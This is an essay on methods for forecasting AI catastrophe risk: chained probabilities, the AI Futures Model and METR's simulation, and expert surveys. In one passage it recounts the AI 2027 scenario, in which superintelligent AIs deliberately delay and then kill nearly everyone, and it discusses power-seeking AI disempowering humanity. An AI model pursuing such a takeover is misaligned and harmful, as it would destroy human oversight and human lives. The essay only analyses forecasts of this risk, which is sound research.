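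The same habits can make a risk look too high if the chain describes survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity has to succeed at five tasks to survive, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of success. Multiplying these chances gives a 33% chance of survival and a 67% chance of catastrophe. If success at one task makes success at the others more likely, the true risk is lower.

### What the forecasters replied

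In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. Carlsmith had expected objections to the six-step format and included an appendix with shorter versions of the argument, which also gave about 5%. This suggests that the estimate did not depend on the number of steps, but only weakly, because Carlsmith chose all the numbers and already knew the first total.

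He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without every step. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. But he thought that not splitting a claim into steps was also risky, because a forecaster might not notice how many separate things had to be true.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked in their paper whether their own framework was a trick. They replied that its requirements were general enough to cover many different routes to AGI, and that they had estimated each requirement for a world already on its way there. In such a world, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than otherwise. They also expected higher risks of war and regulation, because rival countries and worried citizens would react to AGI, and of engineered pandemics, because progress in AI would make biotechnology easier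 to misuse. Conditioning on early success therefore raised some of their later estimates and lowered others.

Their 41% for 2100 shows, as they intended, that the framework can produce high probabilities, and it supports their view that the short deadline explains much of the 0.4%. It doesn't show that they raised the numbers for 2043 far enough. A reader in 2026 who grants the algorithms, the fast learning and the low running costs, and changes nothing else, gets 10%. But if those three requirements are met by 2030, there are 13 years left to build robots, chips and power plants, instead of the few years they mostly had in mind. Suppose this raises the chance of enough chips and electricity from 46% to 80%, and the combined chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to 70%. With robots still at 60%, the total is 34%. These new numbers are only illustrative, but the total depends heavily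 on how far the rest of the chain is revised when the early steps go well.

### Near and far deadlines

Lost time matters most when the deadline is near, because the steps can barely fit before it. It hardly matters when the deadline is far away, because almost every step that will ever happen has time to happen. Common causes still matter then, because they affect whether the steps happen at all.

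In a hypothetical example, a chain of three steps leads to catastrophe. In half of all worlds, AI is hard to control and each step has a 90% chance of ever following the one before. In the other half, that chance is 30%. A step that does happen takes 10 years on average. A forecaster makes both errors by using the average chance of 60% for every step and giving each step the whole period until the deadline.

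| Deadline | Careless product | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 years | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| 40 years | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| 80 years | 21.6% | 37.3% |

The product is nearly twice the true probability at 10 years and just over half of it at 80 years. The errors cancel at about 24 years, but they would cancel later if the steps were slower and earlier if the steps had more in common.

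Carlsmith wrote 49 years before his deadline, so lost time probably made little difference to his total. Suppose APS systems arrive at a constant hazard rate that matches his 65% chance by 2070, and any catastrophe follows after an average of 10 years. If he ignored that delay when he chose the later probabilities, correcting for it would lower his total only from 5.1% to 4.4%. He could have made a much larger error by not raising the later probabilities enough. If the chance of a $1 trillion disaster were 80% instead of 65%, and the chance that it went on to disempower humanity were 60% instead of 40%, the total would be 9.5%.

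In 2023, lost time was a serious concern for forecasting AGI by 2043, because all ten requirements had to fit into 20 years. It is still a concern for robots and power plants, which take years to build however good the software is. A forecaster can account for lost time by estimating how long each step takes and simulating the whole sequence, but the simulation also needs to include causes that affect several steps at once, or the total will still be wrong.

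## Simulating the whole sequence of milestones

A computer simulation can account for lost time and common causes together. The modeller lists the uncertain quantities, such as how fast computing power will grow and how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and gives each a range of plausible values. The computer picks a value for every quantity, calculates what would happen from today onwards, and repeats this thousands of times. Each repetition, called a run, is a complete history with its own date for every milestone. In a run where computing power grows slowly, the slow growth delays both the early milestones and the later ones.

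### Reading both probabilities from the same runs

Eight invented runs are enough to show how the counting works.

| Run | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 2 | 2028 | 2029 | Never |
| 3 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 4 | 2030 | 2036 | Never |
| 5 | 2032 | 2034 | Never |
| 6 | 2035 | 2041 | 2043 |
| 7 | 2041 | 2052 | Never |
| 8 | 2060 | Never | Never |

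A catastrophe happens by the end of 2035 in two of the eight runs, so the probability of a catastrophe by that date is 25%. Superintelligence arrives at some point in seven runs, and a catastrophe follows in three of them, so the probability given superintelligence is 43%. Among the four runs in which superintelligence arrives by 2035, the probability is 50%.

Each run also shows the time between milestones. Superintelligence arrives within three years of the automated coder in half of all runs, but in all of those where the coder arrives before 2030. A forecaster who estimated the dates and the lags separately would have to remember to include this link between an early coder and a short lag.

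With 10,000 runs, random sampling typically shifts an estimated probability of 25% by less than half a percentage point. Possible errors in the equations or the ranges are a far bigger worry, and more runs don't reduce them.

### From the automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project published a detailed simulation of this kind, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025 and revised it during 2026. It has five main milestones.

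| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's best researcher, which automates AI research fully |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
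| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The model measures the gap for the third milestone, a superintelligent researcher, in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent one is nine above it. The model also limits an automated coder to 5% of the company's computing power and a superhuman researcher to 1%, so a system that needs more than its share to do the work does not count.

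A run begins with the automation of coding. The first version of the model forecast this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of programming tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They preferred uplift because it is clearer how much uplift would amount to an automated coder.

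A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI had already doubled programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In the full model, each doubling takes less time as AI takes over more of the work, and Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027.

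Once AI does all the coding, the company can run experiments faster, but it still needs people to decide which experiments are worth doing. The project calls this skill research taste. The second stage lasts until AI matches the best human at it. This stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, if its taste improves fast, and if the company has enough computing power to run the extra experiments.

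In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. AI with better research taste builds better AI, whose taste is better still, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. If not, progress slows until more computing power arrives. In some runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the self-improvement slows down.

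The model calculates all this for AI research and then translates it into general ability, a step the project admits is very rough. Tadepalli (2026) objects to this step in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointing out that people with long timelines usually dispute the link between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence. They expect outside obstacles, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields other than AI research, to delay the later step. In the model, the step from superhuman researcher to TED-AI is one more result of AI research, so those people would reject its lags even if they accepted its early dates.

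### Dates and lags in the results

The project publishes the model's results and each forecaster's own view, which they reach by adjusting those results for what the model leaves out. In August, Halstead's dates for the automated coder fell between those of his two colleagues. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by January 2029 and 90% by January 2050, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

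The lags between milestones come from the same runs. In December 2025, with Lifland's settings, 26% of runs went from the automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds chip factories or speeds up the rest of the economy. He thought these effects would take longer to matter than better software, so they changed his three-year figure much more than his one-year figure. He also expected companies with plenty of AI labour to move towards research that needs less computing power.

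Two changes in August shift these odds in opposite directions. The new version simulates the training of each AI model, so a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a new system with it, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. But Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. According to the AI Futures Project, this estimate is the main reason he and Kokotajlo disagree about takeoff. They also disagree about when the automated coder will arrive, because they choose different values for some of the forecasting model's settings and have different intuitions about how soon progress in coding agents will produce one.

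None of the five milestones is a catastrophe, so the model on its own gives no probability of harm. A forecaster has to add a harm to each run and decide when it counts as having happened. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the point after which human decisions no longer matter from a visible takeover and from everyone's death. These can be years apart. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, as Lifland describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in 2027, but the AIs wait until 2030 to kill nearly everyone because they first want to be sure they can survive without people. A forecaster who asked about extinction by 2029 would count such a run as safe.

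### The earlier forecast for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that made the project famous, describes only one possible history. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for superhuman AI because they considered it the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. They supported the scenario with separate forecasts for timelines and takeoff. The takeoff forecast assumed that a "superhuman coder" existed and used the scenario's date for it, early 2027. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder. It requires AI that can match the output of 30 times as many programmers as a company has, each as good as the company's best programmer and 30 times as fast.

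For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long people would take to cross it without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up research at the start and end of the gap. They then simulated the time between the two milestones. Suppose a gap would take people four years without AI, and AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 at the start and by 20 at the end. If the multiplier grows exponentially with progress, the gap takes about five months.

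This method produces only the lags between milestones. It assumes that computing power stays constant during takeoff, so the lags would be the same if the coder arrived in 2035 with far more chips available. The forecasters can conveniently move the starting date without changing the takeoff forecast, but doing so treats the two as unrelated. Lifland said on AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped place the story's milestones relative to one another, but that moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

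A single story also represents unlikely events badly. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will always leave it out, yet over two years it has a 52% chance of happening at least once. A simulation that drew such events at random would include it in about half of its runs.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story with events and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which, counting from the story's publication in April 2025, moves the takeoff to between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Stretching the whole timeline this way makes the arrival date and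 speed of takeoff perfectly correlated, with later takeoffs being slower, whereas the original takeoff forecast had no correlation between them.

### Why the early runs were more explosive

The AI Futures Model lies between those extremes. The project measured the link using a number called b, which is the length of each doubling of AI's contribution to research divided by the length of the previous doubling. It calculated b from improvements in research taste alone, assuming no increase in computing power. If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

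Suppose the first doubling takes three months. With b at 0.7, roughly the median case for the *AI 2027* forecast, ten doublings take less than ten months. With b at 1.2, the median case in the newer model, they take six and a half years.

With Lifland's settings, b was below 0.7 in 17% of all runs but in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. The runs with b below 0.7, which were the most explosive, were therefore about twice as likely as the average run to reach a superhuman coder that year. Still, nearly two thirds of the runs that did were less explosive than *AI 2027*'s median case.

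Takeoff can be fast in the newer model even when better taste alone would not make it so, because computing power keeps growing. The 17% and 35% are therefore not the chances of a fast takeoff. In 38% of all runs, takeoff was at least as short as the older forecast's median, although only 17% had such a low b.

Part of the link follows from how the model works, since AI that greatly speeds up research will do so both before and after it automates coding. The project also added to the link by assuming that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste probably does too. That assumption seems reasonable, but it means the 35% partly reflects the modellers' own belief that early takeoffs are faster.

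Kokotajlo doubted the link partly because a late takeoff could draw on a large stock of computing power. He also suspected that the first methods to reach the milestone would use that power wastefully, so AI researchers could then make rapid gains by removing the waste. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thought arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular settings.

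The dispute affects near-term forecasts most. Suppose the automated coder has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, and superintelligence follows within a year in 30% of all runs but in 50% of the runs where the coder arrives in 2027. The probability that the coder arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year is then 10%. A forecaster who multiplied 20% by 30% would get 6%. If Kokotajlo's suspicion is correct, the true probability could be lower than 6%, with more of the fast takeoffs coming decades from now.

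### Giving some runs more weight

Halstead joined the forecasts in August. With his settings, 70% of the model's runs had an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and preferred 60% and 80%. To get those numbers, he changed how much each run counted instead of searching for new settings.

Taking "nearly 90%" as 90%, the table shows roughly what this does. The last column is invented.

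| Automated coder arrives | Share of runs | Weight of each run | New share | Fast takeoff in these runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 0.86 | 60% | 40% |
| 2030–2035 | 20% | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| Later or never | 10% | 2 | 20% | 15% |

The runs themselves are unchanged, but those with late arrivals now count for more. These runs have slower takeoffs in this example, so the chance of a fast takeoff falls from 34.5% to 32%.

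The method assumes that if the coder arrives in a given year, what happens next does not depend on why it arrived then. Halstead's reasons for later dates make this doubtful. One was that companies might struggle to get AI to reason soundly and do what they want, which could hold back the automation of coding even if the AI's technical skill kept growing. Such an obstacle would probably slow takeoff as well. But the model's late runs are late for other reasons, such as slow growth in ability, so doubling their weight still leaves the obstacle out.

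He dealt with some of the missing causes by editing the runs before he reweighted them. To represent AI that helps make chips, he gave each run a maximum time from automated coder to TED-AI, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Half the runs therefore finish within five years whatever the model calculates. If the model alone gave a 60% chance of finishing by then, the edited runs would give 80%. He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, because real research has delays that a simple model leaves out.

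In November, Lifland and colleagues applied a harsher form of weighting by discarding every run that did not fit new evidence. METR had guessed that about 80% of the doubling in speed at Anthropic came from AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept only the runs with that speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the speed-up was growing more slowly in the remaining runs.

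Filtering runs by evidence can change the lags between milestones as well as their dates. The remaining runs have settings that make AI unusually good at speeding up research, and the same settings affect takeoff. Evidence about the present therefore also affects the forecast for the step from superhuman researcher to TED-AI, which METR did not study. Tadepalli argues that this evidence should not change anyone's mind about that step. Two people could both give a 75% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 but disagree about how often TED-AI would follow by the end of that year. If one thinks it would in two thirds of those cases and the other thinks one fifth, their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 are 50% and 15%.

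Relying on so few runs is also a problem. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When so little of a model's output matches what happened, its equations may be wrong, and the surviving runs may match by accident. The newer model had put the superhuman coder about five years later than the *AI 2027* model, and about two of those years came from allowing for less help from AI before coding was fully automated. That was the largest single reason for the difference, and it is the part that METR's estimate most directly calls into question.

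The forecasters looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion, and they did not simply adopt February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September, and other simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They decided that some time in 2027 was likely. Mowshowitz put the chance of that at somewhat under 50%.

Weighting and filtering show what to expect after learning something, but not the effect of a policy. To estimate that, a modeller has to change an input and rerun the simulation. Lifland did this for a policy in which companies wait 14 days before using each new model for research. The wait delayed the superhuman researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four, compared with the 37-day delay that Gould and Bostock found for superintelligence. Because the delay grows along the sequence, a forecaster who moved every milestone back by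 two weeks would be about right for the first but would underestimate the time between milestones.

### Clocks other than the calendar

In the AI Futures Model, a milestone arrives when "effective compute" reaches a certain level, and does not depend directly on the year. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ten times as many chips would raise it as much as software that needs a tenth as many. The model uses separate forecasts of chips and researchers to calculate the year AI reaches that level.

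The project's website now mainly shows progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August the leading score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. If, hypothetically, some dangerous ability requires a score of 191, AI will reach it in two years at that rate, or in three years at 10 points a year. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI would be at 191 can therefore make different dated forecasts only because one of them expects a chip shortage.

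The two forecasts are harder to separate because AI affects the clock. Once AI does much of the research, reaching 175 makes the next points come faster, so the forecast of inputs has to include AI as well as chips and people. The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast used a different clock, the number of years people would need without AI's help, but it had to estimate the same speed-up to convert those years into months.

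The level of ability may also not be enough to determine the risk. Safety research by humans, legislation and international talks all take calendar time. If AI gains 30 points in three months instead of two years, people have an eighth of the time to prepare for the same system. A forecaster who gives the risk at a score of 191 averages over fast and slow paths to that score, just as someone who gives the risk "given AGI" averages over arrival dates.

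Two AIs with the same score can also have different strengths. One might reach 191 mainly through better mathematics and another mainly through better planning, and they may not be equally dangerous. The forecasters now doubt that a single number for training compute can describe how capable a system is.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, reduces the same ideas to a few equations with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa worried about how much the larger model depended on time horizons. One parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought that direct measures such as uplift would give tighter estimates, and the AI Futures Project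 shifted toward such measures in August.

Kwa's model follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f. This share depends only on effective compute, which is the amount of computing power C times software efficiency S:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v).

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how fast the share rises after that. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so L researchers get through as much work as L/(1 − f) would without AI. At 90% automation, each person's work counts ten times. Software then improves at the rate

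dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. With α at 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, 99% automation multiplies the effective workforce by 100 but research output by only about 2.5. Most of the work still has to wait for experiments.

The calendar date affects the simulation through computing power (C) and the number of researchers (L). Kwa assumed that each year until 2029, C would grow 2.6-fold and L would double, and that both would grow more slowly afterwards.

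The value of v is very uncertain. Across Kwa's range, the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% automation runs from about a thousandfold to about 240-million-fold. He estimates that in January 2026 software was improving fivefold a year and that, with growth in computing power included, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, the two increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. The simulation also includes the speedup from automation and the later slowdown in chips and hiring. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

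Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates the last fraction of the work and that unfinished human tasks always hold up the rest. He still found it hard to get dates after 2036 unless progress stalled or governments or companies slowed it down. This suggests that the larger model's general conclusion does not depend on its most elaborate parts. The 2032 median now looks late because the model behind it predates METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

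Kwa drew the underlying estimates independently of one another, whereas the AI Futures Project deliberately correlated some of its parameters. In Kwa's runs, any link between early automation and fast later progress therefore comes from the equations or the shared starting point, not from an assumption that AI that codes well will also have good research taste.

His runs cannot replace the larger model's lags between milestones, because he meant his model to cover only timelines and did not model research taste separately. If AI became much better than people at choosing experiments, takeoff could be faster than his equations allow. A reader could use his runs for the probability of 99% automation by 2030, but would need another forecast for how soon superintelligence would follow.

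## What surveys found when they fixed a date, a milestone or both

A modeller can estimate the risk by a date and the risk given a milestone from the same model runs, so the two estimates are always consistent. Survey respondents seldom do such a calculation, and a small change in wording can change their answers a lot. Most surveys about AI risk ask only about a date. A few also ask about a milestone, and their results give a rough idea of how much the milestone matters to respondents.

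### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The forecasts that Hadshar compared with the Future Fund's 15% came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

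A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of all people died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 were left. Hadshar reported these medians for harm caused by AI:

| Harm | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
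| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These probabilities are all for events by a fixed date. The AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the figures don't show whether the experts thought AGI was more likely to arrive, more dangerous, or both.

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants further questions, this time without rewards or team discussion. ChatGPT came out during this period. For one question, which defined AGI almost as the FTX Foundation had, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar also reported how likely they thought this was. The second row below gives the same people's earlier tournament forecasts, except for two of the 23 AI experts, who had not made any.

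| | 78 superforecasters | 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by 2100 and tripled the experts'. The more likely forecasters already think AGI is, the less assuming it can raise their estimate, so the experts' smaller increase doesn't mean they thought AGI mattered less. If AGI by 2070 has a 13% chance and extinction can happen only with it, assuming AGI multiplies the risk by 1/0.13, or 7.7. If AGI has a 20% chance, assuming it can multiply the risk by at most 5.

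The two groups look much more alike when the probability of AGI by 2070 is multiplied by the risk given AGI by then. For the superforecasters, 13% times 1% is 0.13%, or 58% of their overall risk. For the experts, 20% times 6% is 1.2%, or 60% of theirs. Both groups therefore put roughly three fifths of their risk in futures with AGI by 2070, and the rest in futures where AGI comes later or never.

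These calculations are rough, partly because the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey's question was about human extinction and named no cause. In the tournament, superforecasters put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same figure they later gave on the assumption of AGI. Many respondents probably took the later question to be about AI, since a literal reading would mean that assuming AGI added nothing to the total risk. But if some of them included nuclear war or pandemics, the true increase in AI risk was less than fourfold.

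Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' risk estimate but added only one percentage point to the experts'. The experts seem to have expected any extinction to follow AGI fairly soon. The superforecasters either expected a long delay after AGI or were including other dangers from the extra century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, estimates from a worried group and a sceptical group were also closer over a longer horizon. The groups gave 20% and 0.12% by 2100, but 40% and 30% for a broader set of harms over a thousand years.

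The institute also asked about transformative AI, whose arrival it defined as a year in which world output is at least 15% above its previous peak. The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% if that happened by 2070, half their figure when the milestone was AGI. The economy must survive the arrival of powerful AI for a while to grow that much, so this condition may exclude the fastest catastrophes. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 23 respondents.

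The superforecasters' timelines depended even more on the definition. About thirty of them forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and they gave a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. When AGI meant cheap substitutes for human labour, the larger group gave 13% by 2070. They gave less than 4% for transformative AI by 2070. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters' predictions about chip prices, spending and algorithms imply a much higher chance, about 35%, when entered into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her model defines transformative AI by comparison with the industrial revolution, which explains some of the gap.

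### AI researchers in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part. The median dates were 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and most also received one of three questions about extinction.

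| Question | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, given high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The version with a 100-year limit was new, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from just below zero to about four points. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell by six points, which would rarely happen by chance, so the limit probably had a small effect.

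The small effect of the 100-year limit makes sense for someone who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and any disaster soon afterwards, but less sense for someone who thinks the danger starts with the full automation of labour. The median date for full automation is 2116, which leaves a nearly even chance that it comes after the 100 years are over. Either the respondents had the earlier milestone in mind, or they paid little attention to the limit.

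The question's wording changed the answers more than the time limit did. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean probability three percentage points higher than those asked the general question.

The question that assumed the milestone gave an even stranger result, a mean extinction risk of 9%, compared with 16.2% without the condition. If only high-level machine intelligence could cause extinction, assuming that it arrives should not lower the risk. Futures with high-level machine intelligence can account for at most 9 of the 16.2 points, so at least 7 would have to come from futures in which it never arrives, which hardly anyone believes.

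The question format is a better explanation. For the first question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, while for the others they gave a single probability for a disaster. Some may also have classed permanent disempowerment as bad rather than extremely bad. Whatever the reason, subtracting one answer from another doesn't measure the effect of the milestone.

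Grace and colleagues also varied the wording of their timeline question. Half the respondents gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, while the second group's implied the same chance after 17. Earlier rounds of the survey had found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

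That difference affects any risk calculated from the dates. In the earlier worked example, with a 20% eventual risk and a mean lag of ten years, the probability of harm within 25 years is 8.9% if the median arrival time is 17 years and 5.3% if it is 34 years. Respondents who agree completely about AI could therefore appear to disagree about the risk over the next 25 years because they were asked for a date in different ways.

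Grace and colleagues reached the combined date of 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require choices that affect the result. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added a third approach. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from asking directly but far below the 93 years for the full automation of labour.

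The researchers could not explain why the date for full automation was so late. Only the respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those who forecast full automation may have allowed for wars and other setbacks. They had also just thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

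Answers were steadier when questions counted time from the milestone. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. In 2016 the figures were 10% and 50%. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of the milestone moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Some of this stability comes from people favoring round numbers, since the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% over the same period while the median stayed at 5%.

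### An even chance of AGI in 2057

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. The AGI forecasts the institute collected in spring 2026 come from the panel's eighth wave. The experts' median year for AGI was 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance.

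Multiplying by 80% removes the condition:

| By | Given agreement before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For the probability without the condition to reach 50%, the figure in the middle column must be 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is around 2057. Reading the published median as "AGI is as likely as not by 2050" puts the date about seven years too early.

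The 40% is an approximation, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. A second expert gives 80% and 20%, and a third gives 95% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own probabilities for AGI by 2050 are 54%, 16% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%.

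The shortcut is exact if ranking the experts by how sure they are of AGI gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. The two rankings are plausibly similar, so 40% is probably not far off. The institute could get the exact figure by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, which implies about 40% by 2047. Four years earlier, superforecasters in the tournament had given 13% by 2070. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, and its members are not all the same people as in the tournament, but much of the change must come from AI's progress since 2022. If they still thought that AGI by 2070 carried a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, the amount it contributes to the overall risk of extinction by 2100 would have at least tripled, from 0.13% to over 0.4%.

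Even the new dates may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts of the longest programming task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a person. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

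### Catastrophe after slow or rapid progress

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on the panel's ninth wave, held in May and June 2026. It gives the experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe again means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

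| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio falls because the scenarios specify AI's capabilities only up to 2030. Until then, AI that outperforms people at everything exists only in the rapid scenario. After 2030, AI in the slow scenario can catch up, and a 2050 deadline gives it twenty years to do so. The gap in percentage points still grows, from 0.9 to 4 to 8, because later deadlines leave more time for something to go wrong in both scenarios.

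If slow progress only postponed the danger, the ratio would keep falling after 2050. Suppose the AI of the rapid scenario exists in 2030 in one world. In the other, it arrives after a median delay of 20 years, with the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Suppose also that the AI carries the same eventual risk in both worlds, and that any catastrophe comes an average of 20 years after the AI arrives. The rapid world's risk would then be about three times the slow world's by 2050, but only 1.2 times by 2100.

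The experts' ratio for 2100 is still 5, which suggests they think either that powerful AI would be much safer if it came later or that after a slow start it might never come. Their written explanations support the first reading, since optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. However, the medians are round numbers, and raising the slow-scenario median from 2% to 3% would lower the ratio for 2100 from 5 to 3.3.

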